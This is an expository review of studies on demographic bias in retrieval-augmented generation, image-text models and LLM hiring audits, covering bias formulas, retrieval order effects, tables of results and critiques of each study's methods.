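They also built a small corpus with 176 documents about men and 176 about women, and varied the proportions. The embedder that gave balanced answers on the even corpus was still the best after small shifts in the proportions, so a developer may not have to retrain it after every minor update to the corpus. With a heavily retrained embedder, the relationship was no longer linear. The general pattern held for a second embedder and for other corpora.

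A reverse-biased embedder could still cause errors on questions with only one right answer. If a man proved a theorem and someone asks who proved it, an embedder that prefers documents about women may retrieve a document about the wrong mathematician. The general tests suggest that such errors aren't common overall, but an average could hide lower accuracy on questions about men. Kim and colleagues note that they corrected one bias at a time, between two groups, and that the sensitivity may change with the task or the prompt.

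### Several documents and their order

Most RAG systems give the generator several documents. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the formula by giving each position in the list its own weight:

R = w₁ × E₁ + w₂ × E₂ + … + L + error

E₁ is the average bias of the documents in first place, and w₁ is how strongly they affect the answers. Suppose w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 0.2 and L is −0.1. If the first document is always about a woman and the second about a man, R is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. In the opposite order, R is −0.4, so the balance of the answers reverses even though the generator receives the same two documents.

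To estimate real weights, the researchers set the probability that each position would hold a document from one group or the other. They tested 36 combinations of these probabilities with two documents, 64 with three and 243 with five. Testing each document count on four generators, for both gender and politics, gave 24 settings. In each setting, they fitted the weights on four-fifths of the combinations and predicted the rest.

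The formula predicted the bias of unseen combinations in 17 of the 24 settings. For politics, it accounted for 90% to 99% of the variation in every setting. For gender, it accounted for about 99% with two documents, but results were less consistent with more documents, and as low as 40% for Gemma with five. The formula assumes that the documents' effects add together, which may fail when a model compares documents or refuses to answer.

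Llama gave most weight to the first documents for both gender and politics, while Qwen gave more weight to later documents on gender and spread its weights fairly evenly on politics. In the gender tests with five documents, some positions had negative weights, so putting a woman's biography there led to slightly fewer answers that named women. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting documents may interfere with each other. They use the weights in a reranking algorithm called FARO. A developer who only wants to move documents about one group up the list also needs to know the weights, because the effect depends on the generator.

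Adding documents generally lowered the gender bias score, but it stayed far from zero. The table gives the scores with ordinary retrieval from the biographies.

| Generator | No documents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.07 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.76 | −0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.26 | −0.79 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.03 | −0.67 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.42 |

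Some of these numbers are misleading because a refusal counts as zero. Mistral's perfect score without documents came from refusing every question. Gemma refused 15% of the questions with one document and 54% with five. Among the questions it answered, the share of men rose from about 89% to 95%, so its apparent improvement came entirely from refusals.

On politics, the corpus was balanced and the retriever nearly so, and retrieved documents reduced the bias of the most skewed generators. Llama's score went from −0.72 to −0.30 with one document, although retrieval increased another bias in the same model.

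### Gaps in accuracy and ranking

In these experiments, either group could supply a good answer. Skewed retrieval can also make a system less accurate for one group. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, using topics and Wikipedia articles from the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track, a public collection for research on search. They gave Llama 3 8B a topic and two articles, one from each group, and asked which was relevant. The model could also answer "both", "neither" or "insufficient information".

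The clearest change was in geography. Without retrieval, the model was right 49% of the time when only the non-European article was relevant, and 37% of the time when only the European one was. With five retrieved documents, the figures were 38% and 46%, so a 12-point gap in favor of non-European articles became an 8-point gap in favor of European ones. For gender, a gap of less than one point in favor of women became a 4-point gap in favor of men. When neither article was relevant, retrieval lowered accuracy from 52% to 22%, a drop similar to the loss of "unknown" answers in other experiments.

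The retriever affected these gaps more than any other part of the system. Wu and colleagues compared BM25 with two sizes of the E5 embedder, using questions for which both articles were relevant. Answers tended to favor women when the system used BM25 and men when it used the large E5, and were closest to balanced with the smaller E5. Dutta (2026) also recommends choosing an embedder carefully, as a way to reduce bias that takes few resources, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models*, a study of police search systems.

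To find out why the two sizes of E5 differed, Wu and colleagues measured how high each ranked the relevant articles. Their measure averages 1/rank, counting first place as 1, second as 0.5, and anything below fifth as 0. In one of the systems they tested, the smaller E5 scored 0.54 for articles about women and 0.43 for articles about men, while the larger scored 0.20 and 0.24. They conclude that larger embedders may be more biased, but the smaller model had the wider gap, in favor of women. Answers using the smaller model may have been balanced because it ranked articles about women higher, which offset a preference for men in the generator, as a reverse-biased embedder would.

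Another test supports this explanation. The researchers gave the model the two correct articles and changed only their order. The share of correct answers that named only the man was 13 percentage points higher than the share that named only the woman when the man's article came first, and 1 point higher when the woman's came first. A generator without any preference would have favored whichever person came first by about the same amount in both orders.

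### What the generator uses

A list of retrieved documents doesn't show which ones the generator used. *Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) therefore distinguishes three measures. *Exposure* is the number of documents from a group that reach the generator. *Utility* is how much a document improves the answer when it is the only one in the prompt. *Attribution* is whether the document's text supports the answer, according to a separate language model.

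The systems had to write a Wikipedia article from its title, or the title from the article. Retrieval widened the gaps in accuracy between groups of topics, such as popular and unpopular ones, or old and recent ones. These were not social groups, so the result matters for people mainly if some groups of people, such as residents of rural counties, appear more often in unpopular topics.

Avula, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Fairness Gap Between Retrieval and Generation in RAG Systems*, a study from Amazon, measured influence in open-ended answers. Search researchers usually assume that a document's influence falls steadily with its rank, because people pay most attention to the first results. A generator may draw heavily on a passage near the end. The team therefore computed each passage's influence from the answer:

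influence of a passage = sum of the centrality of each sentence that the passage supports

A sentence's *centrality* is its average similarity to the other sentences in the answer. If an answer has four equally central sentences, three supported by the sixth passage and one by the first, the sixth passage has 75% of the influence.

The researchers tested 368 questions with 8, 16 and 32 passages. They compared each group's influence with a target share, and in every case the answers were further from the target than the retrieved lists were. With 8 passages, each extra point of unfairness in retrieval was associated with 0.97 extra points in the answers. This fell to 0.80 with 16 passages and 0.77 with 32, so the generator could depart further from the retriever's choices when the lists were longer. Larger generators usually came closer to the target.

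The gap between retrieval and answers may be partly an artifact of measurement. The ranking measure gives every passage some weight, but an answer with a few sentences may draw on only two or three passages. The groups' shares of those passages will be uneven even if gender and geography don't affect which passages the generator uses. A passage can also support a sentence that the model produced from its training instead of from the passage. Comparing the results with passages chosen at random from the same list would help separate a real preference from these effects.

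### Whether equal numbers are the right target

Most of these experiments treat equal numbers as fair. Kim and colleagues, for example, call a system unbiased when R is zero. This is reasonable for their questions, which all have correct answers of both genders, but not every search should return equal numbers. A question about the first people on the moon should return men. Someone who asks for a typical list of 18th-century generals may want it to reflect history, even if the numbers are unequal.

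Zhao and colleagues write that equal frequencies are a target for their test because of how they built the questions, and "not a general requirement". An imbalance shows a preference across the whole set, but it doesn't show that any single answer is unfair. They also left sports out of the corpus because real gender distributions in sports are skewed, but they kept engineers, of whom only 12 out of 379 were women.

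Avula and colleagues compromise by setting the target at the average of a group's share among the relevant documents and its share in a reference population, which is an even split for gender and the world population for geography. If 7% of the relevant documents about physicists were about women, the target would be about 28%, compared with 50% for an equal split and 7% for a purely proportional target. The same list of physicists could pass or fail depending on which target the researchers chose.

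Even where equal numbers are a sensible goal, a balanced total can hide stereotypes. If a system names a man for every science question and a woman for every question about dance or fashion, R is zero as long as there are equally many questions of each kind. An embedder tuned only to bring R to zero could produce this pattern, so developers also need to check the balance within each occupation.

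## Experiments with images and with text placed beside images

Removing a person's apparent sex or age from a photograph is harder than deleting "she" from a sentence, because clothing, posture and background give some of the same information. Researchers test how an image affects a model's answer by changing one detail in the image, obscuring the person, or intervening inside the model. When a picture is unclear, models usually identify the person as a man. Even when the picture is clear, adding neutral text can change the answer.

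### Pictures that differ in one detail

A counterfactual pair of images shows the same scene with only the group cue changed. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) uses images of a kitchen that is empty or contains a man, a woman, or both. Another set changes only the color of a construction worker's hat or a nurse's scrubs.

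They measured the model's internal vectors as well as its answers. Their score, LALS (Latent Association Leaning Score), takes the vector for one patch of the image and finds the 20 most similar words in a balanced list of male and female terms, such as "father" and "mother":

LALS = (female words − male words) ÷ 20

If 14 of the 20 words are female, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. An image's score is the average over the 5% of its patches that lean most strongly in either direction. Images without people scored close to zero. In the kitchen image, the man's and woman's patches leaned in the expected direction.

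Color had a large effect. A pink hat cut the male lean for construction workers by about half, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female lean for nurses compared with blue ones. A model can therefore associate a picture with a gender even when the person's face and body don't indicate one.

### The male default in unclear pictures

For their main experiment, Marin-Llobet and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate pictures of faceless or obscured workers, 60 for each of 15 occupations. A human annotator discarded any picture with visible signs of gender. Four open models were asked to describe what the person was doing, and three of them almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and called 80% of the delivery drivers men.

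The researchers then asked the models to guess "male" or "female" in one word. The table gives the share of "female" answers.

| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Florist | 66% | 15% | 17% | 12% | 18% |
| Nurse | 87% | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
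| Makeup artist | 98% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% |

Most errors were toward "male" answers. The models labelled most hairdressers and babysitters as men, but no male-dominated occupation got a majority of "female" answers. A score like BBQ's would count "male" for a hairdresser as an answer against the stereotype, so models with this bias could appear fair.

The pictures may not be completely neutral. If the image generator tends to draw men, a faceless figure might have a man's build, and "male" would be a reasonable guess. Answers were similar for real photographs, but these showed only construction workers and nurses, not hairdressers and babysitters, for whom the male answers were most surprising.

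The internal scores often differed from the answers. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, LALS leaned female in the middle layers of the network and then fell sharply near the output. For male-dominated occupations, the male lean lasted through to the output. Removing a gender direction from the middle layers made "female" answers less common, and adding a female direction could turn a "male" answer into "female", while a matched random change did not. This suggests that the female association has some influence on the answer, even though it usually doesn't determine it.

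A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training had a milder form of the same pattern, so instruction training probably strengthened the suppression but didn't create it. Products such as image search use a model's vectors directly, so a test of written answers could miss an association that affects their results.

### Searching photographs for healthcare workers

Embedders can compare a phrase with photographs just as they compare a question with documents. In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested four embedders from the CLIP and OpenCLIP families. For each of 33 healthcare roles, they used a phrase such as "Photo of a dentist" to search FairFace, a collection of face photographs designed for demographic balance. They then counted the 100 best matches by gender, race and age group.

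The table shows averages over the four models. With seven racial groups, an equal share would be 14%.

| Role | Men | Largest racial group | Aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 68% | Indian, 33% | 16% |
| Psychiatrist | 86% | White, 28% | 30% |
| Nurse | 4% | Latino, 24% | 10% |
| Midwife | 6% | Black, 39% | 19% |
| Speech therapist | 21% | White, 30% | 35% |
| Ambulance driver | 91% | Indian, 31% | 12% |

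All four models associated nursing with women and ambulance driving with men, but they disagreed about many other roles. Men made up 78%, 24%, 81% and 13% of the dermatologists, so none of the models was balanced even though the average was 49%. Race also varied, with Indian faces the largest group for 28 roles in one OpenCLIP model and for nine in the other, so an audit of one embedder is a poor guide to the biases of another.

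The age results are less convincing. Siddiqui and colleagues report age as the strongest bias because adults dominated almost every search, but their "young" group consists of people under 20, so an unbiased score would require a third of the surgeons to be that young. Comparing roles with each other is more informative, and it shows a higher share of older faces among psychiatrists and speech therapists.

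The size of the gender and race effects may also overstate the embedder's preferences, because the test covers only the top 100 matches and ranking can exaggerate a slight preference, as it can with documents. The results show whom a user would find in such a search, but not how strongly the embedder associates a typical face with a profession.

### Example pictures in the prompt

Some systems show a model a few pictures with sample answers before the picture it has to describe. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested how the gender of the people in these examples affects six models. They used up to eight examples, showing only men, only women, equal numbers of each, or a random selection. They measured bias as the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, so a negative number means the model does worse on women.

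The effect was strongest when models had to choose "his" or "her" for a person at work. In pictures of a single worker, MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored −27.5 without examples and 27.2 with eight examples of women, so its bias reversed. In pictures of two people, Qwen-VL was wrong about 85.5% of the women after eight examples of men, but 9.7% after eight examples of women. Models may have repeated the pronoun from the examples, which would explain why errors rose mainly for the gender not shown in the examples.

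The same shift was much smaller in captions. Phi-3.5-vision had the largest difference in errors about women, with an error rate of 2.25% after male examples and 0.79% after female ones, or roughly 24 and 8 mistakes among 1,065 pictures. A caption that didn't mention gender counted as correct. Qwen3-VL, one of the newest models tested, showed no such effect in captions, though it did in the pronoun tests.

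When the models answered questions about a picture, the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the answers rarely need gendered words. Another explanation is that the picture usually made the answer clear. Retrieved stereotypes also had much less influence on BBQ questions that contained enough information to answer them. A test with ambiguous questions about the pictures would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

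Choosing examples by similarity did not prevent the bias. Two-thirds of the pictures in the main captioning pool showed men, and similarity search picked mostly pictures of men. With eight examples, Phi-3.5-vision scored −2.25 or −2.35 depending on the search method, compared with −1.88 when every example showed a man. Balancing the pool made up only part of the difference, because the nearest pictures in a balanced pool can still be mostly of one gender. Standard measures of caption quality hardly changed in any of these tests, so a developer who tracked only quality wouldn't have noticed the bias.

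Because the examples contained both captions and pictures, it is hard to tell which caused the shift. In another test, the researchers kept the captions but replaced the photographs with generated pictures. For captions that mentioned gender, the gap in errors usually shrank, at best from 2.53 to 1.63 points, but in a few cases it grew slightly. The pictures therefore seem to matter, but much of the effect may come from the captions repeating "a man" or "a woman" eight times.

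### Neutral text beside a clear photograph

A multimodal RAG system gives the model retrieved text together with an image. In *The Cost of Context*, Jung and Wang (2026) tested whether the text can make a model misread a person it had previously read correctly. They used FACET, a set of photographs labeled with each person's gender and profession. The model had to write a short story about the person's workday using "he" or "she". In one condition, it also received a gender-neutral version of the introduction to the Wikipedia article on the profession. An answer was correct if the pronoun matched the gender label.

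Overall accuracy barely changed. It fell from 84.9% to 84.3% for a Qwen2.5-VL model (listed as 7B in the main results and 3B in the appendix, with the same scores) and rose from 90.2% to 90.9% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. But many individual results changed, and these changes can be calculated from the published rates. The last two columns give percentages of all photographs.

| Model | Accuracy with text | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
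|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.3% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 90.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Jung and Wang use "recorruption" to mean a correct answer becoming wrong. This happened to 5.4% of Qwen's originally correct answers and 2.6% of DeepSeek's. Losses were often larger in their other tests, which added several documents to chest X-rays and satellite pictures. Most of those documents described a different case or place, so conflicting text may be more harmful than neutral text. Losses also varied by model. On the same satellite pictures, one model lost 25% of its correct answers and another lost 6%.

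The proposed cause is competition for attention. Before a model writes a word, it assigns weights to all parts of its input, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers measured the image's share in two ways:

- Mass: the sum of the weights on the image's patches
- Sharpness: 1 − (entropy of those weights ÷ the highest possible entropy)

Sharpness is 1 if all the image's attention weight falls on a single patch and 0 if it is spread evenly. Adding text reduced both mass and sharpness. Some loss of mass is expected in a longer prompt, but the loss of sharpness means that the remaining attention on the image was also less focused.

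This explanation is incomplete, because both measures were just as low when the answer stayed right as when it became wrong. Jung and Wang conclude that many correct answers are lucky, since models copy from whichever part of the text they favor. Their evidence comes from chest X-rays, where accuracy was higher when the relevant finding was in the last fifth of the text. In the FACET test, the text gave no gender to copy, so the correct pronouns must have come from the photograph or from assumptions about the profession.

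It is also unclear whether the text increased bias. The paper describes the errors as following occupational stereotypes, but the score counts only matching pronouns. If the text caused as many mistakes about male nurses as about female nurses, it would make the model less accurate without making it more stereotyped.

### Restoring attention to the image

Jung and Wang tested a correction called BAIR (Bottleneck Attention Intervention for Recovery). It first runs the model on the image and question without the retrieved text, and records the mass and sharpness of the attention weights on the image. In the run with the text, it sharpens those weights until they match the recorded sharpness, then raises them all by the same factor to restore the mass. It also lowers the weights at the beginning or end of the text if they are unusually high. All of this happens once, just before the model writes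 its first word.

Suppose the image gets 40% of the attention without text and 10% with it. Multiplying the image's weights by six raises its total from 0.10 to 0.60, while the text stays at 0.90, so the image's share is 0.60 ÷ 1.50, or 40% again. A setting controls how much of this correction to apply, and the best value depends on the task.

BAIR raised Qwen's accuracy with retrieved text from 84.3% to 88.6%, above its accuracy without any text. Most of the gain came from photographs that the model had misread even without the text, and less than one percentage point came from preventing right answers from becoming wrong. BAIR may therefore improve the use of images in general, and sharpening attention without any retrieved text could test this. DeepSeek's accuracy rose only from 90.9% to 91.0%, well within the variation between runs.

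Telling Qwen to prioritize the image barely helped; its accuracy was 84.4%. BAIR took about 5% more time than ordinary retrieval on FACET. It also needs access to the model's attention weights, so customers can't apply it to commercial models they can use only through a public interface.

### Measuring amplification in captions

The amplification measures for classifiers count pairs of labels, such as "woman" and "knife", so they miss differences in meaning between captions with the same labels, such as "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball". In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) built a set of human captions in which men and women appeared equally often with each object, but with different verbs. For example, men were more often lying on beds and women were more often sitting on them. Two classifier measures showed no bias even when the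 split between the verbs was 45 to 5.

An earlier measure, LIC (Leakage in Captioning), avoids this problem by applying the attacker method to whole sentences after hiding the words that state a person's gender. A model amplifies bias if the attacker predicts gender more accurately from its captions than from human captions of the same pictures. But LIC doesn't show whether detecting a woman led the captioning model to mention a knife, or the reverse.

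DBAC (Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning) gives each direction its own score. For the effect of gender on objects, it uses

ω = attacker's accuracy × P(object) ÷ P(gender)

DBAC = (ω for model − ω for humans) ÷ (ω for model + ω for humans)

P(object) is how often the captions mention the object, and P(gender) is how often people of that gender appear in the pictures. To measure the effect of objects on gender, DBAC hides the object words instead, and the attacker predicts the object. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means amplification.

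Nair and colleagues tested the second direction by adapting the masking test for classifiers. They hid more and more of each person so that BLIP, a captioning model, had to rely on nearby objects. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Measure | Nothing hidden | Part of the person | Whole outline | Whole rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIC | 11.3 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| DBAC, object to gender | 10.0 | 17.3 | 28.8 | 33.4 |

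DBAC rose as expected, but LIC didn't. The same was true for race. DBAC also varied less when the researchers changed the attacker's sentence encoder, which makes results from different papers easier to compare.

They then scored 13 captioning models, ten of which were trained on the human captions used for comparison. Eight of those ten amplified the influence of objects on gender, while all 13 models had negative scores in the other direction. The negative scores may be misleading, because ω depends partly on how often captions mention the object. Suppose pictures show men and women equally often, and guitars appear in 10% of human captions and 8% of a model's captions. If the attacker's accuracy is 70% for the human captions and 80% for the model's, ω is 0.140 for the human captions and 0.128 for the model's. DBAC then shows a reduction in bias, even though the model's captions reveal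 gender more clearly.

Human writers also use more varied words than models, which can distort the comparison. LIC replaces any word the model never uses with an "unknown" marker, so "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" can become identical. DBAC instead substitutes the closest word in the model's vocabulary, which preserves more of the bias in the human captions and makes the baseline less likely to be too low.

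### Whether the image part or the language part is the source

Developers want to know which component to fix. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) retrained one component at a time on examples that contradicted stereotypes, keeping the rest of the model fixed, and compared how accurately the model predicted gender for men and for women. In pictures of two people, CLIP had a gap of 30 percentage points. Retraining its text encoder reduced the gap to 17 points, and retraining its image encoder reduced it to 8. In PaliGemma2, which writes text, retraining the text part reduced the gap more, from 45 points to 7, compared with 18 for the image part. Retraining the image part also lowered PaliGemma2's accuracy from 68% to 56%.

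Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the bias is mainly in the images for CLIP and in the text for PaliGemma2. But PaliGemma2's text part is five times as large as its image part, so retraining the text part can change the model much more. Their results are therefore better evidence of where a bias is easiest to correct than of where it came from.

Another method copies *activations*, the numbers that a layer passes on, from one run of the model to another. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, asked a model whether a photograph contained, for example, a female nurse, and then repeated the question with "male". One layer at a time, they mixed activations from the run with the correct gender into the run with the wrong one and measured how much the answer changed.

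In LLaVA-1.5-7B on FACET, a late language layer accounted for 65% of the total effect, compared with about 35% for layers in the image encoder. In InstructBLIP-7B, the shares were 50% for the language layer and almost zero for the image layers. These shares need not add up to 100%. But when the question left out the occupation, InstructBLIP's image layers had the larger effect, so the result depends on the question as well as the model.

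This experiment can't show where visual bias comes from, because the gender cue was a word in the question and the photograph never changed. That word affects the layers that process language, but LLaVA's image encoder doesn't receive the question, so its activations should have been the same in both runs. The 35% may therefore be partly an artifact of the procedure.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their measure could guide debiasing by weakening six layers of LLaVA, one at a time. The correlation between a layer's measured effect and the change in bias was only 0.33, and weakening the layer with the second-largest measured effect barely changed the bias. Weakening the image layers had a large effect, but this may be because the model answers "no" more often when it processes images poorly.

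Marin-Llobet and colleagues trace the male default to image processing. When they gave a model only the name of an occupation such as "nurse", the female association grew stronger in layers closer to the output. With pictures, the association collapsed in the language model's layers as they processed image patches. The image encoder could have caused this, or the language model could handle image patches differently from words.

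The studies disagree partly because some changed the picture, some changed a word in the question, and others changed the model's weights. A better comparison would change the gender cue only in the photograph, then only in the text, and keep the model and everything else the same. Until that comparison is done, a finding that "the vision encoder is biased" is useful for the model and task tested but shouldn't be used to decide how to repair another system.

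### Synthetic pictures and binary labels

Generated images make it easy to control a scene, but they can introduce the image generator's biases. They may also lack the poor lighting, odd angles and partial views that make real photographs ambiguous.

Almost all of these experiments sort people into men and women, usually by how they look to an annotator. Kavuri and colleagues took their training labels from pronouns and other gendered words in captions. Such labels leave out nonbinary people, and can be wrong about anyone whose appearance doesn't match the annotator's expectations. The labels also affect which behavior counts as correct. Xiang and colleagues accepted captions that didn't mention gender, so a model that avoids guessing would do well in their experiment. Jung and Wang told their models not to use gender-neutral pronouns, which doesn't allow a model to avoid guessing.

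## Experiments with names, age, disability and social class

A name in a prompt, an age in a search query or a disability mentioned in an attached résumé can change a model's answer even when it is irrelevant to the task. Researchers can test these details more cleanly than photographs because they can change one word and keep everything else the same. In these tests, the same detail can help or hurt a person depending on the occupation, the question and the surrounding wording.

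### Identical applications with one difference

These experiments usually follow a method that economists developed to study human employers. Researchers write an application, make copies that differ in one cue, and compare the responses. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*, call this method a *correspondence experiment*, to distinguish it from audits in which human actors attend interviews. In a well-known field experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared applicants called Emily and Greg with applicants called Lakisha and Jamal. An employer who received both copies of an application might become suspicious, but a model can process each copy separately, as often as the researchers like.

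*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measures the difference as a callback gap, in percentage points:

gap = [P(yes | male) − P(yes | female)] × 100

If a model would invite 42% of the male applicants and 45% of the otherwise identical female ones, the gap (male minus female) is −3 percentage points. Any systematic difference must be caused by the cue, such as a first name, because nothing else changed. It may be less clear what the cue conveyed, since a first name can suggest race, age, religion and class as well as gender.

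A bias audit can reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it tests hiring decisions or pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models received identical résumés under men's and women's names. They rated the women as more qualified and were up to three times more likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less, in some models about 89 cents for each dollar offered to men.

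Testing one attribute at a time can also hide a bias. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues used about 361,000 invented résumés and found that leading models favored women but disadvantaged Black men. If the average scores were 80 for white men, 78 for Black men, 82 for white women and 84 for Black women, both races would average 81. A test of race alone would then find no gap, even though Black men scored lower than equally qualified white men.

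Some experiments have a model choose between two candidates. Rozado (2026) did this with 22 models in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. The order of the candidates can affect the choice far more than the cue does. When a man and a woman competed in *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time and the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time.

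That model is now old, but an audit of newer ones found an even stronger effect. *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* had DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with reasoning turned off or minimized, assign nurses to tasks. For technical tasks, the models gave the male and female candidates equal scores and always chose whichever was listed first. Men got exactly half of these tasks because they were listed first half of the time. The even split therefore came from the order of the list, though it could be mistaken for a considered judgment that both nurses were equally suitable.

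For intimate or gender-sensitive tasks, the models chose the man 25% of the time and scored men 3.6 points lower on average. Some patients prefer a nurse of their own sex, so unequal treatment may be defensible here, though it wouldn't be for technical tasks.

### Cues that change what a system retrieves

In a RAG system, a cue can change which documents the model receives and how it uses them. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) tested both effects in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They took 100 short texts and made 21 versions of each by adding a term for race, gender, sexual orientation or age, which gave 2,100 pairs of original and altered texts. For every version, an embedder retrieved four online comments from a corpus of about 140,000. A small language model then classified the text's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral.

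Annotators had already labeled the comments as toxic or not. The number of toxic comments among the four changed in 599 pairs, or 28.52%. Race terms accounted for 47% of these changes, sexual orientation for 29%, gender for 13% and age for 8%.

This ranking is less informative than it looks because the paper doesn't report how many of the 21 terms belonged to each category. If ten of them concerned race, about 48% of the pairs would involve race, so we would expect race to account for about 47% of the changes even if every term had the same effect.

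The 28.52% also includes pairs in which the altered text retrieved fewer toxic comments. The experiment had no control for the effect of adding a word. Lengthening a text often changes which comments the embedder finds, so the researchers could have added a term such as "left-handed" to see how much any extra detail changes the results. The figure shows that retrieval is sensitive to these terms, but not that it is more sensitive to them than to other words.

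Oliveira and colleagues also propose a Retriever Robustness Score. It matches the documents retrieved for the two versions so that the distances between their vectors are as small as possible, then adds two numbers:

score = average distance between matched documents + share of toxicity labels that differ

If the four distances are 0, 0, 0.8 and 1.0, their average is 0.45. If one of the four labels differs, the score is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A score of zero means the retrieved material stayed the same, and the maximum is 3.

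The paper classifies scores above 1.31 as "low robustness", with a high risk of bias. But this cut-off is the 75th percentile of the scores in the experiment, so about a quarter of the pairs had to exceed it. The paper also gives the same value, 1.3089, as the 75th percentile of the average distance alone in pairs whose sentiment label didn't change. Two different sets of numbers are unlikely to have the same 75th percentile to four decimal places, so one of the figures is probably a mistake. The score could still be useful for comparing embedders on the same queries, but 1.31 is not a sensible pass mark for other systems.

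The added terms changed the final sentiment label in 18% of pairs for Mistral 7B, 30% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33% for Nemotron 8B. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main cause, because the categories ranked in the same order in both tests. The counts suggest a looser connection. Mistral's label changed in only 377 pairs, so it stayed the same in at least 222 of the 599 pairs where the number of toxic comments differed. Nemotron's label changed in 693 pairs, including at least 94 where that number was the same. Slight randomness in the models' word choice could also have changed some labels by itself. A run without retrieval would have shown how much the documents contributed.

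The team chose small models because organizations with little computing power can run them. Larger models might give more stable answers, as they did in some of the tests with ordinary web pages. But the retrieval result doesn't depend on the generator's size, so a much larger model connected to the same embedder and corpus would receive the same altered set of comments.

### Résumés that a model writes and then screens

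*Automating Inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in PNAS in November 2026, tested how language models write résumés for job seekers and screen them for employers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned a gender in the prompts and had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. An even split would be 60 résumés per model for each occupation. *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3.

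The women's résumés more often emphasized friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier still identified from the wording which gender the model had been writing for, with 81% accuracy. Hiding applicants' names therefore doesn't hide their gender from a screening model if another model wrote the résumés.

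When the models scored the résumés, the average gap between men and women was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI who commented on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. An experiment with mostly engineering jobs could find a bias against women, and one with mostly nursing jobs could find the opposite, even with the same model.

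A 2.7% gap in average scores can produce a larger gap in who gets interviewed if an employer uses a cut-off. For example, if men's scores average 75 and women's average 73, both with a standard deviation of 10, half of the men but only 42% of the women would score at least 75. In the study's simulation of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

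The researchers also separated the effects of wording and stated gender. Models scored the same document differently when only the gender changed, and gendered wording affected scores too. A woman could therefore lose points both when a model writes her application and when a model scores it. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), which appears to be an earlier version of the study, also reported that the bias grew when models both wrote and screened the applications. But it found discrimination against women generally, rather than the near-zero average in the later version. The difference could come from the newer models or a different mix of occupations.

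When gender was stated, the models recommended 1.6% less pay for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference could reach $186 in occupations where men and women are paid especially unequally. When the researchers used male and female names instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT-5.4 recommended more. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports a similar result from Harvard and MIT researchers, who analyzed 86,000 AI responses and found that the same candidate received different salary advice depending on gender.

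Carrasco Farré notes that 1.6% is far below the real pay gap. The models therefore reduce inequality relative to the labor market, but they are biased if the baseline is equal pay for equal qualifications. The second baseline seems more appropriate for advice to an individual. A woman who asks what salary to request wants to know what her experience is worth, and the average gap between men and women includes differences in jobs and hours that have nothing to do with her.

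Asking the models to be gender-neutral barely changed the results. Detailed information about education and experience made the wording less stereotyped, but the models still scored men and women differently.

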